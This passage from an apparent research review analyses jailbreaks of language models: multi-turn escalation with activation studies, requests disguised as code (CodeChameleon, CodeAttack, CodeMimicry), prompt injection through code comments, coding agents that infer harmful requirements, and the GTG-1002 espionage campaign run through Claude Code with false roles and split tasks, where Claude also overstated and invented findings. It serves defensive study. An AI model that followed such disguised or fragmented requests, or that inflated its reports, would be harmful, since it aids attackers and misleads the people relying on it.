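*M2S* (2025) condensed multi-turn jailbreaks into single prompts and found that they often worked as well or better. This suggests that much of the effect comes from the text itself rather than from the separate turns. It doesn't show that the original attacks were repeated sampling, because the condensed prompt can preserve the order and content of the requests.

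### Internal states during escalation

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, examined how a conversation changes a model's activations. They compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a version protected by circuit breakers, which is training that disrupts harmful replies by pushing the activations for harmful text away from their usual values. In earlier tests by other researchers, circuit breakers had lowered the success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to an average of 3.8%. Automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded against the protected model 54.2% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the unprotected one.

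To find out why, the researchers trained classifiers on activations from harmful and harmless single-turn exchanges. The classifiers labelled more than 99% of new examples correctly. The researchers then took five successful Crescendo conversations, kept the final harmful answer fixed, and varied how many preceding turns they included in the model's context. For each version, they measured the share of the answer's tokens classified as harmful.

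This share generally fell as they added earlier turns, usually most sharply with the first one. It rose considerably when they replaced the conversation with a direct request for the same content. So the same words can register as more or less harmful depending on what comes before them. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that each Crescendo request keeps the model's activations in a "benign" region, so nothing triggers a refusal.

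They also tested whether it matters that the model wrote the earlier answers. Putting the entire history into one user message made almost no difference to the classifier's results, and the attack generally still worked. This agrees with the evidence for role confusion and casts doubt on the idea that a model gives special weight to its own words. When they blocked the model's access to its earlier answers, the final answer looked more harmful in some conversations, while in others the user's questions seemed to account for most of the attack's effect.

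But the classifiers were trained only on single exchanges, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may be detecting some other difference between those exchanges and long conversations. Placing the same harmful answer after an unrelated harmless conversation would have helped to check this. The study also looked closely at only five conversations, all successful attacks, so it can't show whether failed attacks affected the activations differently.

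Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the refusal direction instead, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In the final layer, the signal was 2.35 for a direct harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of a STAR conversation, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. About 94% of the drop came at the first turn, although the paper describes the decline as steady. That turn also introduced the role and the softened wording, which may explain most of the drop better than escalation does.

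In the same study, conversations from the multi-turn attacks ActorAttack and X-Teaming kept a clearly positive signal along the refusal direction, yet the attacks succeeded on 79.0% and 85.5% of HarmBench requests, respectively, with this model. A successful multi-turn jailbreak therefore probably doesn't require a low refusal signal, even if STAR tends to produce one.

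## Forbidden requests expressed as programming tasks

Escalation takes several turns, but code injection can fit a forbidden request into a single message.

### Splitting, disguise and completion

A programming format can change a request in three ways, and most attacks combine them. With the model trained to refuse film spoilers, splitting puts fragments of the question into separate variables for the model to join, as in the earlier request for a thread on inflation. Disguise scrambles the question and supplies a function that shows how to recover it. Completion can leave the question readable but changes the form of the answer, as in the half-written program where the model had to fill in the film's ending.

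A provider can check for harm by filtering the prompt, training the model to refuse, and filtering the reply. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Programmatic Behavior of LLMs*, found all three checks in OpenAI's products. Each format affects these checks differently.

| Format | What a prompt filter receives | What the model has to do | What a reply filter receives |
|---|---|---|---|
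| Splitting | The words, but no complete request | Join the fragments and answer | Usually an ordinary answer |
| Disguise | Scrambled text and a way to decode it | Decode the request and answer | Usually an ordinary answer |
| Completion | Often a readable request inside a program | Fill the gap | An answer inside code |

Disguising a forbidden request as a programming task affects the prompt filter most, while the reply filter often checks the same text it would after a direct request. The model must infer what the attacker wants before it can give a useful answer, so it has much of the information needed to refuse.

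Kang and colleagues argue that prompt filters have a basic limit, because the only way to predict what a sufficiently complex program does is to run it. This is true of programs in general, but the argument does not cover operations as simple as joining two strings. It also does not apply to reply filters, which act after the model has run.

### From joined strings to generated programs

Kang and colleagues observed that models that follow instructions can do some of what a computer does, such as storing values in variables, joining strings, carrying out steps in order and choosing between steps according to a condition. They tested OpenAI's defences on 25 scenarios, five each for hate speech, conspiracy theories, phishing, scams and fake product promotion. The defences stopped the plain request in 12 scenarios, but splitting the request got past them in 11 of those 12.

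Misspelled words and fictional settings did slightly better, succeeding in all 25 scenarios. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the defences were weak than that code is especially effective. The split prompts also asked the model to imitate an imaginary system without filters, which may have helped. OpenAI later blocked many of the exact prompts, but modified versions still worked.

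A year later, two groups put the request into a whole program. *CodeChameleon* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2024) disguised each request and placed it in an unfinished program with a function for decoding it. The function serves only as a guide for the model, and no software runs it. At most 14% of the decoded requests matched the originals word for word, but GPT-4 judged that 86% to 97% had the same meaning.

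*CodeAttack* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) stored the request in one of three data structures, each less like an ordinary sentence than the last, and had the model write its answer into another. *CodeMimicry* (Liang, Huang and Chen, 2026) replaced the fixed template with a second language model that writes a new program for each request and revises it if it fails.

| Attack | Target models | Harmful requests | Average success | Comparison in the same study |
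|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeChameleon | 7, from the Llama-2, Vicuna and GPT families | 820 from three sets | 77.5% | 48.6% for the best other attack |
| CodeAttack | 8, from the GPT, Claude and Llama-2 families | 520 from AdvBench | 51% to 78%, depending on the data structure | 9% for a cipher attack |
| CodeMimicry | 8, released in 2024 and 2025 | 50 from AdvBench | 96.25% | 85.5% for CodeChameleon |

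CodeAttack's abstract reports success more than 80% of the time on every model, but that figure uses the best of the three data structures for each model, and the rate for one version of GPT-4 is exactly 80%. CodeMimicry had up to five attempts at each request. Its first attempt succeeded 75.5% of the time, below the rate for CodeChameleon's fixed template, so its lead on AdvBench seems to come from retrying. (The paper gives CodeChameleon's average as 85.00%, but its figures for the eight models average 85.5%.) On 70 requests from HarmBench the lead was larger, 96% to about 71%, again with up to five attempts for CodeMimicry.

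In the same experiments, the older CodeAttack succeeded only 28.25% of the time on the newer models, including 6% on GPT-5-chat and 4% on Claude Sonnet 4. CodeChameleon is about as old but still worked on most requests. Perhaps developers had trained their models on examples that resembled CodeAttack more than CodeChameleon. The scoring may also explain part of CodeAttack's decline, since Liang and colleagues counted only replies that scored 10 out of 10 for harmfulness. Their judge, GPT-5-chat, was also one of the targets, but it agreed with human experts on about 90% of a separate set of 300 replies.

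### Separating code from disguise, framing and length

A high success rate doesn't show which part of a prompt made the attack work. Ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, give better evidence.

Lv and colleagues compared instructions written as code with instructions written as prose, with and without disguise, on the three Llama-2 chat models. Undisguised requests had little success. Disguise raised the success rate by 24 percentage points for prose instructions and 63 points for code instructions, so much of code's effect on these models seems to have depended on disguise. Leaving out the decoding function lowered the success rate by 30.5 to 47 points, so disguise helped the attacker much less when the model was not shown how to decode the request. CodeChameleon's prompts also include wording that discourages refusals, so these results do not reflect code and disguise alone.

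CodeAttack shows more variation between models. The columns below run from the data structure closest to ordinary language to the one furthest from it.

| Target model | Closest to plain language | Intermediate | Furthest from plain language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94% | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 22% | 28% | 80% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 12% | 32% | 81% |
| Claude-1 | 89% | 87% | 84% |
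| Claude-2 | 24% | 36% | 84% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33% | 88% | 54% |
| Llama-2-70B | 40% | 90% | 70% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 93% | 93% | 82% |
| Average | 51% | 68% | 78% |

Ren and colleagues conclude from the averages that models are less safe when the input is further from natural language. But the attack's success rate rose at each step on only three of the eight models, Claude-2 and the two versions of GPT-4. On GPT-3.5, Claude-1 and CodeLlama, it was already near 90% when the whole request appeared as readable text inside the program, and disguising the request further slightly reduced it. They found that weaker models often misunderstood the most disguised requests and took the first word as the whole task. The averages therefore reflect both fewer refusals and more misunderstandings.

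A smaller test kept the request readable and changed only how the model had to answer. The model had to either give the steps of the task in response to a written instruction or fill in a list inside the program. The table gives success rates on 50 requests.

| Target model | Written instruction | List to fill in |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 6% | 12% |
| Claude-1 | 42% | 92% |
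| Claude-2 | 10% | 24% |

This is the most direct evidence that completion has an effect of its own. The difference is 25 requests on Claude-1 but only three on GPT-4. A similar change to how the model recovered the request raised the success rate on Claude-2 from 2% to 24%. When the recovery step was a written instruction, GPT-4 and Claude-2 tended to replace the harmful task with a harmless one, such as a list of healthy eating habits.

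To test whether more code would strengthen the attack, Ren and colleagues put a harmless sorting program before the attack prompt. The success rate rose from 32% to 42% on GPT-4 and from 36% to 54% on Claude-2. When the same program came before plain harmful requests, neither model gave any harmful answers, just as without it, so harmless code alone did not weaken refusal. But the program also made the attack prompt longer, and finding out whether the gain came from the code would require a comparison with harmless prose of the same length.

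The wording around the program can matter more than the program. Liang and colleagues found that CodeMimicry succeeded on GPT-4o 90% of the time with its full instructions and 72% with a paraphrase of them. The rate was 32% without the wording that ruled out refusals, and 36% with the program alone. Much of the attack's success thus came from an older technique, telling the model not to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt had already found that this worked on GPT-4, and they attributed it to competing objectives.

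The programs also contained much ordinary English. Automatically removing comments and other explanatory notes cut CodeMimicry's success on three models from 90–98% to 20–26%. Without the notes, which contained much of the request, the models may simply have had less information about what to write. Still, the result means that program logic alone conveyed the harmful meaning in only a minority of cases. In the rest, the models were answering a request written largely in natural language but set in a programming task.

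### Does refusal training generalise to code?

Liang and colleagues attribute their results to a "safety generalization lag", a form of mismatched generalisation in which a model's programming skill advances faster than its training to refuse harmful programming tasks. The ablations support a weaker version of this claim. Models that refused nearly every direct request answered many of the same requests when they were placed inside a program, but some of the difference came from disguising the requests and instructing the models not to refuse.

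Refusals carry over to code to some extent. Llama-3-8B-Instruct rejected some of CodeMimicry's programs, and Liang and colleagues compared its activations for 50 rejected prompts, 50 successful ones and 50 harmless programs. From about the middle layers onwards, activations for the rejected prompts formed a separate group, while those for the successful prompts lay close to those for the harmless programs. They then computed a direction from the harmless programs towards the rejected prompts, much like the refusal direction described earlier, and found that the successful prompts scored low along it.

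The low score is partly a result of the method, because the researchers defined the direction using prompts that the model had refused. Their steering experiment is more informative. Pushing the activations from the successful group towards the rejected group made the model refuse programs it had previously completed, and pushing them the other way had roughly the opposite effect. (The paper's description of the direction contradicts its formula, but the results fit the formula.) A similar pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-70B. These models therefore have a working refusal mechanism for code, which the successful prompts did not trigger.

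It is still unclear whether the model recognised the harm in those prompts. Lv and colleagues propose that an aligned model first checks a request for bad intent and then writes a reply, and that disguised requests get past the check. As evidence, they began the Llama-2 models' replies to undisguised requests with agreeable words, and the models produced harmful content in 88% to 99% of cases. But shallow alignment would lead to the same result even if the model recognised the harm. Measuring harmfulness and refusal separately, as Zhao and colleagues did, would be a better test.

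Liang and colleagues partly tested the generalisation claim in another way, by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on 500 CodeMimicry prompts, made from 50 harmful requests, and 100 harmless programs. On 50 other requests, the attack's success rate fell from 90% to 62%. This suggests that a lack of such examples in training was one cause of the weakness. But the attack still worked on most requests. Because the test used the same attack as the training, it also doesn't show whether the model would refuse harmful requests in other forms of code.

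Circuit breakers, a training method that did little to stop Crescendo, lowered CodeMimicry's success rate on a Llama-3-8B model from 90% to 8%. Poor generalisation to code may therefore be a weakness of common refusal-training methods more than of safety training as a whole.

Refusals may also vary between programming languages. Ren and colleagues found that translating CodeAttack from Python into Go raised its success rate on Claude-2 from 24% to 74%, which they attribute to Go being rarer in training data. However, C++ is common in the same data and reached 72%, so rarity explains little of the increase on that model. Rarity fits the GPT-4 results better, with 12% for Python, 16% for C++ and 40% for Go. On Llama-3.3-70B, CodeMimicry worked on 96% to 98% of requests in each of four languages, rates so high that a difference between languages would be hard to detect.

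### More capable models

CodeChameleon succeeded on about 67% of requests to the two Vicuna models, while several attacks that used no code succeeded on more than 90%. Lv and colleagues think Vicuna's weaker programming skill explains the lower rate. Limited ability may have protected Vicuna, as it apparently protected GPT-3.5 Turbo from requests in Base64. A more capable model can decode harder disguises, which helps the attacker, but it might also be better at noticing what the disguised request is for.

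Neither CodeChameleon nor CodeAttack supports a general rule that larger models are safer or more vulnerable. In the Llama-2 family, CodeChameleon's success rate fell from 86.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model to 74.5% on the 70-billion-parameter one, while CodeAttack succeeded more often on the larger model with all three data structures. The two studies used different prompts and judges.

CodeLlama-70B allows a closer comparison because it is Llama-2-70B trained further on code. The most readable version of CodeAttack succeeded 93% of the time on CodeLlama and 40% on Llama-2. The intermediate version succeeded 93% of the time on CodeLlama and 90% on Llama-2. The extra training on code may have made the model more likely to complete programs, or it may have weakened its refusals more generally. Testing both models with plain harmful requests would help to distinguish these explanations.

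CodeChameleon succeeded on 70% of AdvBench requests to Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 100% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its success rate was 94% for both GPT-5-chat and the older GPT-4o. Changes in safety training between releases could easily affect these rates more than changes in ability. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

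A model's capability also affects how useful a successful attack is. In the study by Kang and colleagues, people rated scam emails from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were. ChatGPT's emails averaged 4.42, compared with 1.66 to 2.26 for three weaker models.

### When the forbidden output is itself code

In the attacks above, the program mostly just contains a request that the attacker could have made in prose. But when an attacker requests malicious software, the code itself is the harmful product. A programming format is natural for such a request, so an unfamiliar form is a less obvious explanation if a model fails to refuse.

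In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied such requests with an attack called CodeJailbreaker. They suspected that safety training mainly teaches models to look for harm in the instruction. Their prompts therefore give a harmless instruction to update some software and describe the malicious function in a commit message, the short note a developer attaches to a change. The prompts also tell the model to act as a software maintainer, so they differ from explicit requests in more than the position of the harmful description.

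The tests ran seven models on RMCBench, a benchmark of requests for malicious code. Five were general models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two were specialised for programming. In each table cell, the first figure is the share of replies in which the model did not refuse, and the second is the share in which the code also matched the malicious description.

| Task | Requests | CodeJailbreaker | Explicit request |
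|---|---|---|---|
| Write code from a description | 182 | 79.12% / 64.76% | 49.37% / 42.62% |
| Complete a function | 36 | 92.06% / 82.94% | 75.39% / 64.28% |
| Fill in a block of code | 64 | 98.21% / 79.24% | 96.20% / 74.77% |

Even when the purpose of the request was explicit, the models almost never refused to fill in a missing block of code. They refused much more often when they had to write the program from a description. This fits the idea that existing code makes completion the likely continuation, but the comparison is not controlled because the three tasks used different requests.

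CodeJailbreaker averaged 92.06% on function completion, but results varied widely between models. It reached 94% to 100% on the five general models, compared with 80.56% on CodeLlama-13B and 77.78% on DeepSeek-Coder-7B, which are specialised models. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the developers may have given these two models special safety training for code. They cite CodeLlama's technical report, which states that the model was safer than GPT-3.5 in adversarial testing.

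The results for explicit requests make this explanation less convincing. In function completion, the two specialised models complied with 80.56% and 75.00% of explicit requests, while the general models averaged about 74%. The specialised models were therefore no better at refusing openly malicious requests. Unlike with the general models, the attack barely increased their compliance. CodeLlama complied with the same number of requests under attack, and DeepSeek-Coder complied with one more out of 36.

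Limited ability could explain this at least as well. The specialised models have only 7 and 13 billion parameters and may have had trouble following a long prompt about a software change. When writing code from a description, they produced 97 empty programs between them, compared with 16 from all five general models. The first figure counts an empty program as a failure to refuse, but not a confused or irrelevant reply. The published success rates don't separate such replies from refusals, so a lower rate may reflect misunderstanding. The difference between the two kinds of model also nearly disappeared when they had to fill in a block, so special safety training would have to be quite narrow to explain the results.

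The lower exposure of the small specialised models here is consistent with the high rates for CodeLlama-70B under CodeAttack. That comparison was between a much larger code model and its base model, whereas this one is between small specialised models and large general ones. Neither study isolates how specialising in code affects a model's response to requests for malicious software.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as harmful code. Liang and colleagues ran the programs that CodeMimicry elicited and found that 97.1% were valid and ran successfully. This shows that the models did not write only broken code, but it does not show that the programs were harmful, because a program that only prints text also runs successfully. Ouyang and colleagues used a closer measure of harm by checking whether each program matched its malicious description, though their judge was a language model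 that did not execute the code.

### Why code alone does not reveal intent

Refusing more requests for suspicious code would also affect people who protect computer systems, such as penetration testers, who attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before criminals do. *Good News for Script Kiddies?* (2025) describes a framework built on language models that helped less experienced testers achieve competitive results, but it also notes that models often refuse to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a weakness. *LLM Harms* (2025) lists other defensive uses, including debugging secure code and identifying patterns in threats.

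The code alone may not show whether a request should be refused. A backup program reads the files in a folder and copies them to another computer, and spyware can do exactly the same. The copying is acceptable if the owner of the files has agreed and criminal if not, but the program usually contains no evidence of that agreement. A comment that claims permission is easy to write, so the model can't treat it as proof. A legitimate tester may also ask for an exploit without explaining who authorised the work.

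The surrounding request sometimes makes the purpose clear, for example if it asks how to hide the copying from the owner. But splitting work into ordinary functions removes much of this evidence, and professional programmers split work the same way. A model that judges each function separately may therefore help with a harmful program, while one that refuses every function that could be misused would be of little help to programmers.

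Models can also write harmful code when the request isn't malicious. *Usability as a Weapon* (2026) tested whether demands for convenience or flexibility would lead models to leave out security measures. One type of demand succeeded 98.1% of the time on GPT-5.2-chat. Models should accept requests for convenient software, so the failure here is writing insecure code rather than failing to refuse.

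## Coding assistants and agents

In a software project, the developer's request may be a small part of what the model reads. A completion tool, which suggests the next lines as a programmer types, gives the model the surrounding code and comments, and sometimes the file name and other open files. A coding agent, which can also edit files and run programs, reads configuration files, test results and error messages as it works. Several people may have written this material, and some of it may come from forums, outside libraries or other language models.

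A chat template can label a file as part of a user's message or a tool's output, but it doesn't label who wrote each line. Munir, Quinzan and Roberts (2026), in *Hidden in the Comments*, divide the context into D, the text that the developer wrote, and U, the text from untrusted sources. The model draws its completion y from

p(y | D ∪ U),

where D ∪ U is everything in the two regions together. Unless some other software marks the boundary, an instruction in U has the same standing as one in D. A single instruction can also reach many projects, because a popular software package may have more than 100,000 others that depend on it.

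### Completion tools in 2024

In *Security Attacks on LLM-based Code Completion Tools*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested whether these extra inputs could carry a jailbreak. They used GPT-4 to write 80 requests that violated OpenAI's usage policy and to judge the replies from GitHub Copilot, Amazon Q and three general-purpose OpenAI models.

According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot read the file's name, the code in the current file and code from other files in the project, so the researchers tried putting the request in each. The attack succeeded 72.5% of the time with the request in the file name and 52.3% with it in another file. The most effective version put the request in the current file's code and succeeded 99.4% of the time on Copilot and 46.3% on Amazon Q. The same version succeeded 68.3% of the time on GPT-3.5, 23.8% on GPT-4 and 36.5% on GPT-4o.

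Cheng and colleagues conclude that completion tools are much more vulnerable than general models. But Copilot ran on a version of Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming, so the model's age may explain much of the difference. The pattern also has an exception, since Amazon Q, a completion tool, was less vulnerable than GPT-3.5, a general model.

The 99.4% figure also depended on code that already contained the opening of an answer. Without that opening, success fell to 7.5% on Copilot and 5.0% on Amazon Q. Shallow alignment would predict a large drop, but in these cases the tools mostly wrote ordinary program code. So the low rates may mean that the tools didn't treat the text as a question, rather than that they refused to answer it.

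Completion tools have little time for safety checks, because a suggestion has to appear while the programmer is typing. Cheng and colleagues found that the tools relied mainly on detecting sensitive words, although Amazon Q often stopped early when a completion was sexual. The tested versions are outdated, but the study's point about inputs still applies to newer tools, because a filter that reads only the current file will miss a request in a file name.

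### Insecure instructions in comments

The user was the attacker in those tests, but in *Hidden in the Comments* (October 2026) the user is the victim, which makes the attack prompt injection. For example, a file that a developer copies from a forum might contain a comment with an instruction to name every variable after a fruit. When the developer asks an assistant to finish the file, the assistant follows that instruction. An attacker could instead plant a comment that asks for an insecure way of handling passwords, and the developer might not notice the result.

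Munir and colleagues tested ten open models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, four of them base models and six further trained to follow instructions. The attack set contained 700 unfinished web-application functions, each with an insecure operation requested in a comment. The comparison set contained 700 ordinary Python tasks with harmless instructions. Each model completed every task once. The researchers ran five automated detectors on the completions and counted a completion as vulnerable if any detector found a security weakness of at least medium severity.

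Between 77.4% and 92.3% of the completions in the attack set were vulnerable, compared with 1.7% to 5.1% in the comparison set. Most of the weaknesses were severe. One detector matched known insecure patterns and might just have been flagging the code the researchers had asked for, so they repeated the count without it. The rate in the attack set fell to between 62% and 79% for eight models and between 46% and 54% for the other two.

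The gap between the two sets overstates the effect of the comments. Every function in the attack set passed a user's input to a sensitive operation, such as a database query, while most tasks in the comparison set left little room for a security mistake. Munir and colleagues acknowledge this and cite earlier work by Pearce and co-workers, who found weaknesses in roughly 40% of Copilot's completions in security-relevant situations without any attacker. A fair baseline could therefore be much higher than 5%. Measuring it would require testing the same 700 functions with secure comments in place of the insecure ones.

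The prompt also asked the model to complete the parts the comments marked. Nothing in the prompt indicated that an outsider had written the comments, so even a model that could reliably rank its sources would have had no reason to ignore them. The experiment measures how readily models follow insecure instructions in code, but not how often they would follow one from a file they had reason to distrust.

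### Why insecure code may not trigger a refusal

Munir and colleagues argue that getting a model to write insecure code differs from an ordinary jailbreak. Developers train models to refuse openly forbidden content by giving them explicit examples of what to decline. Insecure code looks like other code and, in the paper's words, "provides no comparable refusal trigger", so an attacker can request it with a plain instruction, without a disguise or false role.

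Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions supports this argument. If refusal training gave much protection here, the tuned models should have written far fewer vulnerable programs, but they did not.

| Model family | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0 | 92.3% | 84.1% |

Across all ten models, the base models averaged 86.5% and the tuned ones 84.5%. The researchers call the two groups equivalent because the 90% confidence interval for the difference, −5.5 to 9.5 percentage points, lies within the 10-point margin they had set in advance. The interval does not fit within a 5-point margin. The tuned model also did better in all three pairs, so tuning may give some protection, though clearly not much.

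In one example from the paper, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a larger model outside the main experiment, refused a direct request to write code that let users' input set administrative attributes, but wrote the same insecure code when the request appeared as a comment in an unfinished program. Since the model evidently could refuse such a request, mismatched generalisation explains its behaviour better than the lack of a trigger does. This is only one example, but it suggests that the two explanations may apply to different models.

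The ten models in the main experiment had received little safety training. The study tested no closed models and no complete assistants, which may add their own instructions or filter suggestions. The results therefore can't be generalized to the commercial products that most programmers use.

Weaknesses of this kind are also hard to find after the model has written the code. Bandit, a common tool that scans Python programs for security problems, caught only about a fifth of the vulnerable completions. A language model acting as judge missed about a third, and combining it with two scanners still missed about a quarter. These figures are measured against the other automated detectors, since no person checked which completions were vulnerable.

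### Agents that infer a harmful requirement

An attacker who plants a comment still has to state what they want. *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies projects in which the agent infers the attacker's goal without being told. The paper's opening example is a harmless program with gaps in a list of names. An older chatbot asked the user what to do, and a recent one suggested names but waited for a reply. A coding agent based on the same recent model ran the program, read the error message, filled in the names and reran the program until it passed.

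The model trained to refuse film spoilers could fail in the same way. A company might ask it to finish a program that tests a spoiler filter, where the file of example spoilers that the filter should catch is incomplete. The obvious way to make the test run is to write the missing spoilers, even though nobody has asked the model for any.

Wu and colleagues call it internal safety collapse when a model refuses to write something on direct request but writes it after inferring from a program and its error messages that the task requires it. They built 53 projects of this kind in eight fields, from machine learning to chemistry. Their main measurements used three projects that test tools for detecting harmful or unusual text. GPT-4o scored the output from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and only a 5 counted as a failure. The table averages the results from the three projects.

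| Model | Whole project in one prompt | Agent working in the project |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.7% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 87.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% | 77.3% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96.7% | 74.3% |

With the project in a single prompt, the average was about 92%, compared with 51% for the best of 14 earlier jailbreaks. The researchers used no persuasion, cipher or false history, but the project's data included the harmful request in plain words, and they designed each project so that the agent could finish it only by writing harmful content. "No adversarial wording" fairly describes the instruction to the agent, though the project as a whole was adversarial.

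Wu and colleagues also read one model's reasoning. When the model received the whole project at once, the harmful requirement was immediately visible, which could lead to a refusal. When it worked as an agent, the requirement emerged step by step, and the model sometimes labeled the content harmful before writing it. The researchers suggest that role confusion may contribute, because the model reached the harmful conclusion in its own reasoning and may give more weight to that conclusion than to a user's request.

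This account predicts higher failure rates for agents, but in the table only Claude and GPT-5.2 had higher rates as agents, and by small margins. The rate was 17 points lower for Gemini and 22 points lower for Grok when they worked as agents. An agent has more opportunities to get the programming wrong, so a lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that it refused more often.

Lack of skill did protect some older models. Qwen2.5-14B wrote the harmful data in 22% of cases when it had no example of a finished project, and in 96% after seeing one. Newer models needed no example. Every frontier model the researchers tested failed in at least one configuration, and their public list of cases now covers 62 models, including Claude Fable 5. The list is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only projects that had already made at least one of five test models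 fail.

### A jailbreak or a misjudged purpose?

These projects count as jailbreaks because the files are part of the model's input. Wu and colleagues describe their method as an adversarial setup with the same goal as jailbreak attacks.

However, the usual explanations for jailbreaks leave out the possibility that an agent considered the purpose of the task and found it acceptable. An agent may write hateful text to test a filter, for example, because the test requires such text. The researchers tested whether the purpose mattered by asking for the same kind of content in three settings.

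| Setting | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine test of a safety classifier | 97% | 98% |
| Invented task with no real tool behind it | 43% | 94% |
| Question-answering task with no need for harmful content | 23% | 73% |

GPT-5.2's failure rate fell by 74 points when the harmful content had no reason to be there, so the model was apparently sensitive to what the content was for. Pressure to complete a task should, on its own, have produced similar failure rates in all three settings. DeepSeek-V3.2 was much less sensitive to the content's purpose. The settings may also have differed in how clearly they showed the model what to write, which could account for part of GPT-5.2's drop.

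GPT-5.2 may therefore have erred by treating a plausible purpose as sufficient. An agent can't confirm that anyone will use the text for testing, and the text is equally harmful if someone copies it from the file. The stakes also vary between projects. Insults for testing a hate-speech filter are easier to justify than the molecular structures of controlled substances, which some other projects required. A careful agent could supply mild examples, or stop and ask the user, as the older chatbot did with the list of names.

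Refusing all such work would also block useful projects, because the data can serve the purpose that the project claims. Wu and colleagues used the generated examples to train Toxic-BERT, a model that detects abusive text. Its F1 score for insults, which accounts for both missed insults and false alarms, rose from 0.450 to 0.829 on a standard test of hate-speech detection.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

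In September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group the company calls GTG-1002. The BBC's *AI firm claims Chinese spies used its tech to automate cyber attacks* reported that China's embassy in the United States denied involvement.

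The attackers gave Claude a false professional context. According to the full report, they claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms, but in Anthropic's shorter public account, they told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, they claimed the work was defensive testing, which Claude had no way to check.

The attackers also built software that broke each intrusion into small technical tasks and passed them to separate instances of Claude. The software kept track of the whole operation, so an instance could receive a task that looked legitimate without any information about the others' tasks. Each task could be worded plainly because it didn't include the purpose of the attack. *FragBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks split into harmless-looking fragments across sessions, lists GTG-1002 among the incidents it draws on.

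Dividing the attack into smaller tasks probably does not fully explain why Claude complied. Anthropic also reports that Claude kept records of the attack as it progressed and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. Somebody testing a client's defences has little need to sort data this way, so some instances probably had enough information to doubt the story. The false role may have mattered more at that stage, but Anthropic has published no prompts or experiments that would separate its effect from that of dividing the tasks.

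The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people making perhaps four to six critical decisions in each intrusion. The attackers had to check Claude's results because it exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as login details that didn't work.

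Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began developing systems for detecting autonomous attacks earlier. The day after publication, it corrected a claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The corrected figure was thousands of requests in total at the peak, often several per second.

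### What outside experts questioned

Much of the criticism concerned missing evidence. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations could look for in their own systems. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had shared them privately. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told the BBC that the report made "bold, speculative claims" without verifiable evidence.

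Other experts questioned how autonomous the attack was. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, pointed out that outsiders couldn't tell which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes the researcher Daniel Card, who called the announcement a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get more out of the models than anyone else.

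Klein described the operation to CyberScoop in more modest terms than the report's headline figures suggest. He said that people had built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and that an operator had to review Claude's results before it moved to the next stage. He estimated that the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "partially autonomous", which fits his account.

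These doubts affect the 80% to 90% estimate more than the explanation of the jailbreak. None of the critics offered evidence that the attackers used another method to get past Claude's refusals. Anthropic's Logan Graham told a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the attackers had compromised neither the company nor Claude's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

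### Who writes the misleading text and who can intervene

The four cases put different people in a position to prevent harm.

| Case | Who supplies the misleading text | Who is harmed | Who can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests hidden in a completion tool's inputs | The user | People affected by the forbidden output | The tool's provider |
| Insecure instructions in comments | An outsider whose text enters the project | The developer and the software's users | The developer, code reviewers, the tool's provider and the site that hosts the file |
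| Projects that require harmful data | Whoever prepares the project, usually the user | People affected by the harmful data | The model's developer and the agent's provider |
| GTG-1002 | The user, through a false role and divided tasks | The targeted organisations | The provider, and the targets' own security teams |

A warning about a suspicious comment could help the developer, who doesn't want insecure code. In the other three cases, the attacker would normally be the one reading the warning, so the provider has to act on it. The provider therefore needs to check the files an agent writes as well as its chat replies.

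Even checking a whole file may be too narrow when attackers divide a task, because each file can be harmless by itself. Anthropic could connect the tasks because they all passed through accounts on its service. If the attackers had run an open model on their own computers, no provider would have seen the pattern, and only the targets could have detected the attack.

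## What reported success rates do and do not show

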